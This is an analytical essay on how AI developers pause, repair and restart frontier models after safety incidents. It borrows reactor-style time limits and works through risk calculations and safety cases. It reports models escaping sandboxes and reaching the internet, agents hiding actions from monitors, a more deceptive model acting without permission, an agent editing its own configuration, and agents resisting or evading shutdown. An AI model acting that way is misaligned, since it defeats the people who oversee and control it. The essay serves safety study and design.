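After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models (its most capable ones) in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

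On 7 August OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, without waiting for proof. It paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level, and said that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

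OpenAI made these decisions itself, although a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Mia Glaese, who oversees OpenAI's evaluations, told Ruwitch, in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, that the company wanted to feel "really confident" in its safeguards before going much further. Outsiders cannot use either statement to check whether the restart came too early.

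The requirements for restarting were more specific. OpenAI required stronger isolation, so that one compromised workload could not by itself give access to the internet, and monitoring of all RL training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also tested whether the models would repeat the Hugging Face attack. In simulations of the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, since zero attempts in 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test.

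Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new version was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, which needs its own tests, like any retrained AI component.

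### Anthropic's paused tests and training

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests went back to April, so months may have passed before the company discovered the earliest break-in. Anthropic normally runs such tests without an internet connection and tells the model so.

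On 14 August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own cyber evaluations, and stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks with the software in which the model attempts them.

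Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, gives separate conditions for restarting different environments. Most had resumed with a new classifier, a program that flags dangerous behaviour. Some had to wait for a manual review, and others for an improved classifier. The nuclear tables similarly set a separate time limit for each failed valve, but these restart conditions have no deadline because a paused environment adds no risk.

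Anthropic had modified the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. If a model's reward falls whenever a monitor catches bad behaviour, the model can learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The monitor then detects fewer problems, although the real number stays the same. Testing a pump doesn't carry this risk, because a pump doesn't learn from its tests.

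ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was also lifting the pause on external evaluations and moving 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed how badly the models could behave. It added a test in which a hacking exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution, and said the most worrying behaviour remained difficult to find before release.

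### OpenAI's September pause and safety cases

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route existed.

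METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier outside review had also found several vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By contrast, the owner of a reactor that has passed a safety limit can't restart it until the Commission agrees.

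On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a formal condition for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI acknowledges that making one as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives the main rules:

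- Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- The reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, staff immediately start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

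Under OpenAI's proposal, the people who want to continue training have to show that it is safe, whereas at Davis-Besse the NRC staff had to explain why a few more weeks of operation would be dangerous. The pause is also automatic, so it doesn't depend on someone deciding to stop. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it, so a tired engineer could keep a run going with one click unless OpenAI also enforces the 30-minute limit.

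Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, although its board committee and auditors would have access to the documents. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He would count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it, so that OpenAI would have a record of near misses as well as successful attacks.

By November OpenAI had adopted part of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. According to the paper, the company also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

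### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any specific incident. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

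WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. This is the opposite of a completion time, because Anthropic set a minimum pause, after which training starts unless the company decides otherwise. If the safety work falls behind, someone has to argue for another delay while competitors are a few months away.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would notice this. A published criterion for January, such as a test that the new security systems must pass, would partly answer that objection.

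### Running models without safeguards

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened while models ran without their normal safeguards. At a briefing on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, criticised developers for using models internally before much safety testing and without the safeguards of the public versions. According to Gioino, he called the practice "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, without naming any.

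According to Gioino, OpenAI has said that it deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic has said that its models lacked the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* explains that Anthropic switched safeguards off to find out what the models could do. This is a good reason to switch some of them off, because testers would learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refused to attack anything.

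The developer then needs other measures to keep the risk down, as a chemical plant does when it bypasses a safety function. OpenAI relied on the sandbox, but the sandbox was itself software, and the model being tested was good at finding software flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, who audited systems for nuclear plants before becoming chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the download service meant the sandbox was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems.

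Monitoring could have remained on, because it doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI now says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

These replies deal with much of Chan's criticism, but they are still the companies' own rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets the laws of California and the EU. It covers models the company has released, but internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. In July, Booth found no law on the security of internal deployments. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments that would include models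 that large developers use only internally.

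## Whether the risk can be bounded for an AI system

A developer that wants to keep a model running while it repairs a safeguard has to show how much risk the repair time adds. A reactor owner does this by multiplying the extra hazard rate by the duration. For an AI model, the same calculation gives a reliable limit only under six conditions:

- The developer knows the hazard rate while the safeguard is broken.
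- The rate stays steady or grows predictably.
- Someone finds the fault quickly.
- The remaining safeguards fail independently of the broken one.
- The harm is reversible.
- The developer can bring the model to a safe state when the time runs out.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with all its safeguards causes a serious harm once in 10,000 years on average, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁴ a year. With one misuse safeguard broken, the rate rises to 10⁻² a year. The developer accepts an extra probability of 10⁻⁴ for each such fault, which is as much as the model's normal risk over a whole year. The allowed time is then

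10⁻⁴ ÷ (10⁻² − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0101 years ≈ 3.7 days

A reactor's risk-informed completion time (RICT) comes from the same division, but here the time counts from the moment the safeguard breaks. If the developer finds the fault after three days, about 16 hours remain. A developer that counted from discovery instead and used the full 3.7 days would run the model for 6.7 days with the safeguard broken and accumulate nearly twice the accepted risk.

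If the true rate with the safeguard broken is ten times higher, the allowance is under nine hours and runs out long before anyone finds the fault. By the third day, the model has accumulated about eight times the accepted risk.

The rate may also grow, for instance because attackers tell each other about the gap. Let h be the extra hazard rate at the start, g its growth rate and B the risk budget. The risk accumulated by time t is

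∫₀ᵗ h·e^(gs) ds = h·(e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g

Setting this equal to B gives

t = ln(1 + gB/h) ÷ g

In the original example, h is 2.7×10⁻⁵ a day. If h doubles every day, g is ln 2, or 0.69 a day, and t is about 1.8 days.

| Hazard rate with the safeguard broken | Allowed time | Left if found on day 3 | Allowed time with ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² a year, steady | 3.7 days | 16 hours | 37 days |
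| 10⁻¹ a year, steady | Under 9 hours | None | 3.7 days |
| 10⁻² a year at first, extra rate doubling daily | 1.8 days | None | 4.7 days |

Accepting ten times the risk gives ten times as much time if the rate is steady, but only about three more days if the rate doubles daily. A developer facing a growing threat therefore gains more by finding faults sooner than by accepting more risk.

### The hazard rate

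A developer can't measure the rate by counting accidents. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is no higher than 10⁻² a year, the developer would have to run the model for 300 years with the safeguard broken and see no serious harm.

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) suggests testing an AI system for industrial control separately in each range of its inputs, such as temperatures from 70 to 72 degrees, and using the results in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). If the system passed 10,000 tests in one range without a failure, a standard estimate would put its failure probability there at about 1 in 10,000. This works for a controller because nobody is choosing the temperatures to make it fail. People who want to misuse a model look for its weak points, so its failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

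Loss of control is even harder to put a number on. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered estimating its probability but decided against it, for three reasons:

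- No established method breaks such an event into steps that an analyst could quantify.
- No catastrophic case has happened yet, so there is no historical rate.
- Tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the probabilities.

A developer could still put a number into the formula, but the resulting deadline would be a guess.

An estimate can also go out of date. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it.

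The AI system itself may also change. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat safety as varying over time for agents that keep producing new behaviour without a fixed goal, because an evaluation today may not cover what such an agent does later. They cite a report that an agent in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. It took two weeks for anyone to notice that the agent's behaviour had drifted, which is almost four times the time allowed in the worked example. Fully open-ended agents are not yet in wide use, but some current agents already have long-term memory or permission to edit their own instructions.

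An ordinary chat model doesn't rewrite itself, but its developer regularly replaces it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that capabilities can then increase suddenly while the monitors are still calibrated for the old model. A developer that has calculated a repair time for one model therefore shouldn't switch to a stronger one until the repair is finished.

### Finding the fault

Suppose the developer tests the safeguard once a week and a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment. In the worked example, the 3.7 days would then run out before the next test for almost half of all faults. With daily tests, the developer would have at least 2.7 days left when a test found the fault.

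Agents inside a company can be harder to watch. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical monitoring system from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had published. Automated monitors review a session after it ends, and a person sees the flagged cases about 30 minutes later. If an agent works for 24 hours at a stretch and takes a dangerous action at a random moment, the review begins 12 hours later on average. By then other staff may have merged the agent's code into the company's software. OpenAI's newer detectors check every step, which removes most of this delay.

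People can also review only a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's reviewers looked at roughly thirty summaries a week, according to the same study. If the software that selects those summaries stopped recognising one kind of attack, the reviewers could easily miss the fault for weeks.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a jailbreak gets past a classifier, and the developer counts on refusal training to block 99 percent of the harmful requests that now reach the model. If the same wording also defeats refusal training half the time, the model answers fifty times as many of these requests as the developer assumed. If the hazard rate rises in proportion, the 3.7 days shrink to less than two hours.

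A reactor owner may rely on the second diesel generator only if everything it needs works. When an attack defeats one safeguard, an AI developer could apply the same rule by testing the remaining safeguards against that attack. The test would take hours at most, and without it the developer would have little reason to assume that the others still work.

Safeguards can also weaken together over months. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, one set of policies determines what agents may do, how staff review their code and when monitors raise an alert. Staff under pressure to work faster may grant exceptions, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and give each reviewer more code to check. Each change may be sensible, but they all reduce safety at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from published documents and did not confirm that it happens at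 any company.

This would be a serious problem for time limits, because the developer would calculate the allowed time from the last measurements of the safeguards, and all of the safeguards would have become a little worse since then.

### Harm that outlasts the repair

The extra risk from a broken pump ends when a crew repairs it, but a user who obtains dangerous instructions while a filter is broken still has them after the developer repairs the filter. The developer therefore has to count harm that happens months later as part of the risk of the few days when the filter was broken.

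The problem is worst for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals them can run a copy on other computers and remove its safeguards. If the theft happens on the second day of a security fault and the developer repairs the fault on the third, the thief can still be using the model five years later. A time limit on repairing such a fault therefore limits only the chance of a theft, not how long the harm lasts. Carlucci and colleagues found that the security controls in Anthropic's published reports are meant to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or hostile states.

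A risk budget also assumes that the possible harm has a limited size. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity, and therefore the risk, would appear to be infinite. They suggest using the British principle of reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. That principle can justify a precaution, but it doesn't determine how many hours a system may operate outside its safety limits.

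### Reaching a safe state

A developer can usually switch off a chat model quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

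Three days after the public release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, because someone had demonstrated a way round the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. It then trained a classifier to block the known bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

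So Anthropic could reach a safe state within hours, but the repair and staged return took nearly three weeks. A time limit of 3.7 days, as in the worked example, would only have postponed the withdrawal.

The weaker model could provide an intermediate state, rather like hot shutdown in a reactor. If a safeguard for biology fails, the developer could send all questions about biology to the weaker model and leave the rest of the service running. But if the fault is in the classifier that recognises those questions, some will still reach the stronger model. The developer would then have to move every user to the weaker one.

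### A safety case with a one-month limit

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the most complete attempt to calculate a response time for an AI safeguard. Its hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant online and wants to keep the expected harm below a threshold. The possible attackers are novices with little expertise and less than $30,000, who would have to work for at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

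The developer first measures how much its safeguards slow down people who try to misuse the system. Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, a group paid to attack the system, tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how long it takes to get each one. If the system would have banned a red-team member's account, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate red team has measured.

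The next step turns this delay into expected harm:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after trying for time t. Safeguards increase the time it takes a person to get what they need from the assistant, but don't change what they need. A person who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant takes r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the delay that the red team measured.

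Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If the red team needed half a day to get past the safeguards for each request, the safeguards add 50 days, for a total of 70. Suppose also that ten people a year try, and that anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 1 percent chance of causing the harm. If 40 percent of those who try would persist for 20 days but only 5 percent for 70, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from one in 25 years to one in 200 years. The developer then subtracts the harm that these people would have caused without the assistant.

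The calculation also has to cover safeguards that get worse after release. The developer keeps the red team working, pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report, and retrains the assistant and its classifiers on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the developer predicts from the tests that the risk will pass the threshold, it has a "grace period" of one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

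Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case to check whether a month is short enough. In the simulation, people begin their attempts at random times, and then someone finds a universal jailbreak, which makes the assistant answer every request as if it had no safeguards. The risk rises gradually because people halfway through an attempt still need time to finish it. In the example simulation, the risk passed the threshold after three months, which would give the developer two months to notice the jailbreak and one month to respond.

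The month ends before the risk reaches the threshold, so it does not allow a developer to operate above the threshold. In this respect the threshold resembles the 110 °F limit on a suppression pool. But the threshold limits the yearly rate of harm, whereas a risk-informed completion time (RICT) limits the total risk that one fault adds, so a developer could stay just below the threshold for years and still comply.

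### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Separate tests, plus expert judgement about illegal methods |
| Success with an unprotected assistant, and requests per day | Expert estimates that draw on tests of the assistant |
| Attempts a year, people's persistence, damage, and success without AI | Expert estimates |
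| One month to respond | Arbitrary |

Only the first two inputs come mainly from measurements of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they chose the month as a placeholder for the time a real developer would need. The expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so it triples if thirty people a year try instead of ten.

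The simulation also assumes that a universal jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. This is probably its weakest assumption, since news of a working jailbreak could lead more people to try. The risk would then pass the threshold in less than three months.

Another assumption is that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models couldn't yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That is less certain now. Perez cites a July 2026 UK AI Security Institute report saying that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations. Such cheating makes good test results less convincing, though it is different from hiding a willingness to help attackers.

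The biggest restriction is on the kind of threat. The three-month figure holds only because the simulated attackers work slowly. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast threats as an open problem. Many cyberattacks would be fast threats.

Even so, the method helps a developer decide what to measure. A red team's finding that each request takes half a day is real evidence, and the developer can repeat the simulation with pessimistic guesses. If the risk still takes six weeks to reach the threshold, a limit of a few days is fairly easy to defend.

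### What critics say about AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, think most AI safety cases start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the equipment is retired. Many AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. The researchers contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions throughout their development as well as tests at the end.

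The misuse safety case answers part of this criticism, since its tests continue for as long as the assistant is in use. But it starts with a model that is already dangerous. A developer could also try to remove dangerous material from the training data, although it's uncertain how well this works. If it did work, a broken filter would add less risk, and the developer would have a better argument for being allowed time to repair it.

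Another danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Time limits would be especially prone to this problem because the company that calculates the limit wants to keep its model running. With so many uncertain inputs, it can nearly always find plausible values that extend the limit by another week.

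Publishing the inputs would make this harder, because outsiders could see, for instance, that a company had assumed ten attempts a year and ask what happens with a hundred.

### Stopping an agent

An agent is harder to stop than a chat model because it may be partway through a task. If it is moving a company's customer records to a new database, an abrupt stop could leave half of them in the old one. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the law rarely specifies what counts as a safe state.

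Perez compares stopping an agent with stopping older machines. Anyone can stop an escalator with a button, usually safely. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in the right order, and stopping one train affects others on the network. An agent may use models, cloud services and accounts belonging to several companies, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. The agent may also act to prevent people from stopping it.

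There are theoretical reasons to expect this. A system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Perez also cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system that learns from rewards can, if repeatedly interrupted, learn to avoid or seek the interruptions. He concludes that the stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. For example, the developer can cancel the agent's passwords and permissions from outside.

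An agent can be hard to stop even when it doesn't resist. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program dropped that instruction. The agent then started deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

A stop control only helps if someone uses it in time. In February 2026 a man fell and got caught in an escalator near Boston. According to Perez, people walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Staff at an AI company may be unsure whether they are allowed to use a stop control. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published documents name someone who may approve an early internal release of a model, but nobody who may restrict or pause one afterwards. Each company may well have such a person internally.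 OpenAI's 30-minute rule now names the teams that have to act.

The study also finds that a correct decision to stop an agent can come too late, because the warning may be delayed or lost before it reaches the person in charge, or that person may have to wait for a company procedure. If the warning takes 30 minutes and the approval takes two hours, a one-hour time limit has no practical effect. The developer should therefore rehearse the whole sequence and subtract the time it takes from any allowance.

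Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models from different companies each classified about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Of the 1,213 cases he kept, roughly 80 percent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to act for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and the technical means for physical harms and agents. The 80 percent figure is rough because reported incidents are not a random sample and two language models can make the same mistakes.

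The law does little to fill these gaps. Perez examined forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from several countries and found that only seven had a binding requirement to be able to stop a system. None fully explained who coordinates a stop, what evidence people must preserve, or when the system may run again.

### The case for a grace period

Suddenly withdrawing a model can harm people who have come to depend on it, as in a hospital that has reduced its staff. The defenders who used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost it overnight in June 2026. That episode doesn't show how much harm the withdrawal caused, but attackers who used other tools could continue.

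If stopping the model for a week would add more risk than running it for a day with one filter broken, allowing a day for the repair is safer. A developer can make this comparison only if it knows which users depend on the model and what they would use instead.

Stating a limit in advance also has advantages over improvising one. Without a stated limit, developers still keep faulty systems running, but they decide for how long only once the emergency has begun, when a shutdown would be most expensive. Governments may improvise too. The June directive did not disclose a specific security finding. Anthropic objected to the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If a limit had been agreed in advance, both sides could check whether it had been exceeded.

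Staff may also report problems sooner if a report doesn't automatically take the product offline. An engineer who suspects that a filter is weak has less reason to stay silent if the company then has two days to investigate.

### The case against

A broken AI safeguard can make an attack more likely, because people look for such faults and share what they find, whereas a broken generator doesn't make a grid failure more likely. Attackers could also learn from a published time limit how long a gap might stay open. The developer can keep the particular fault secret only if attackers haven't already discovered it.

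Copies of a model also share its faults. A jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, so the hazard rate has to account for every user. On the other hand, the developer can repair every copy at once. If daily retraining closes a gap within 24 hours, there is no need to allow several days.

An agent can take many actions before a person reads the first alert, so a limit on the number of actions would work better than a limit in minutes, much as airlines set the deadline for some deferred repairs in flights rather than days. The developer could let an agent with a monitoring fault finish its current step and then pause it automatically. But a single action, such as sending a password to an outside server, may be enough to cause the harm.

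Theft of the model's weights is the clearest case against a grace period, because shutting down or repairing the system later does not affect the thief's copy. A security weakness that exposes the weights needs immediate isolation, even if the calculated chance of theft in the next day is small.

How strong these objections are depends on how quickly the threat can cause harm. A few days of repair time add little risk when the threat is a novice who needs months of help, but even an hour may be too long when it is a thousand agents with internet access.

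### Time limits and immediate stops

Some authors have come close to proposing completion times for AI. Valiaveedu compares the operating limits of an AI system with a nuclear plant's limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) and suggests that a simpler conventional system take over when the risk rises, but sets no deadline for meeting a limit again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes that the documents governing an AI system, such as its standing instructions, carry expiry dates and conditions for a new review. This limits how long an approval lasts, not how long a system may run with a fault. Neither author applies completion times to AI models by name, nor do Clymer and colleagues or the large developers' policies.

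The six conditions suggest how a developer could sort its faults:

| Fault | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A filter misses a narrow group of requests that could help only a slow attack, and the other safeguards pass new tests | Repair within days | The attack takes much longer than the repair |
| An evaluation is overdue, but the model and its uses haven't changed | Complete within days or weeks | The last result is probably still valid |
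| Monitoring fails for agents with no internet access and no sensitive data | Repair within hours; start no new tasks | Isolation still limits the harm |
| A jailbreak defeats all safeguards against a fast attack | Stop, or switch users to a weaker model | Harm could come before the repair |
| Monitoring fails for agents that can reach outside systems | Pause at once | Nobody would notice an attack |
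| An agent leaves its sandbox or interferes with a stop | Stop at once | The barrier itself has failed |
| Someone may have access to the weights | Isolate them at once | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

The first three faults resemble unmet LCOs because a requirement is unmet but something else still protects people. If a second safeguard fails during the repair, the remaining time should lapse. The clock should start when the fault arose or, if that time is unknown, when the safeguard last passed a test. With weekly tests and an allowance of 3.7 days, this rule would often leave no time for repair, so the developer would have a strong reason to test every day.

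The developer would also need to total the added risk over each year, as a reactor owner does. In the worked example, ten faults in a year would add ten times the model's normal yearly risk, even if the developer met every deadline.

An agent outside its sandbox is closer to a reactor beyond a safety limit. The developer should stop it even if it has done no damage and returns to the sandbox by itself. As with a reactor, someone outside the company should have to agree before the developer restarts it, even in a new sandbox.
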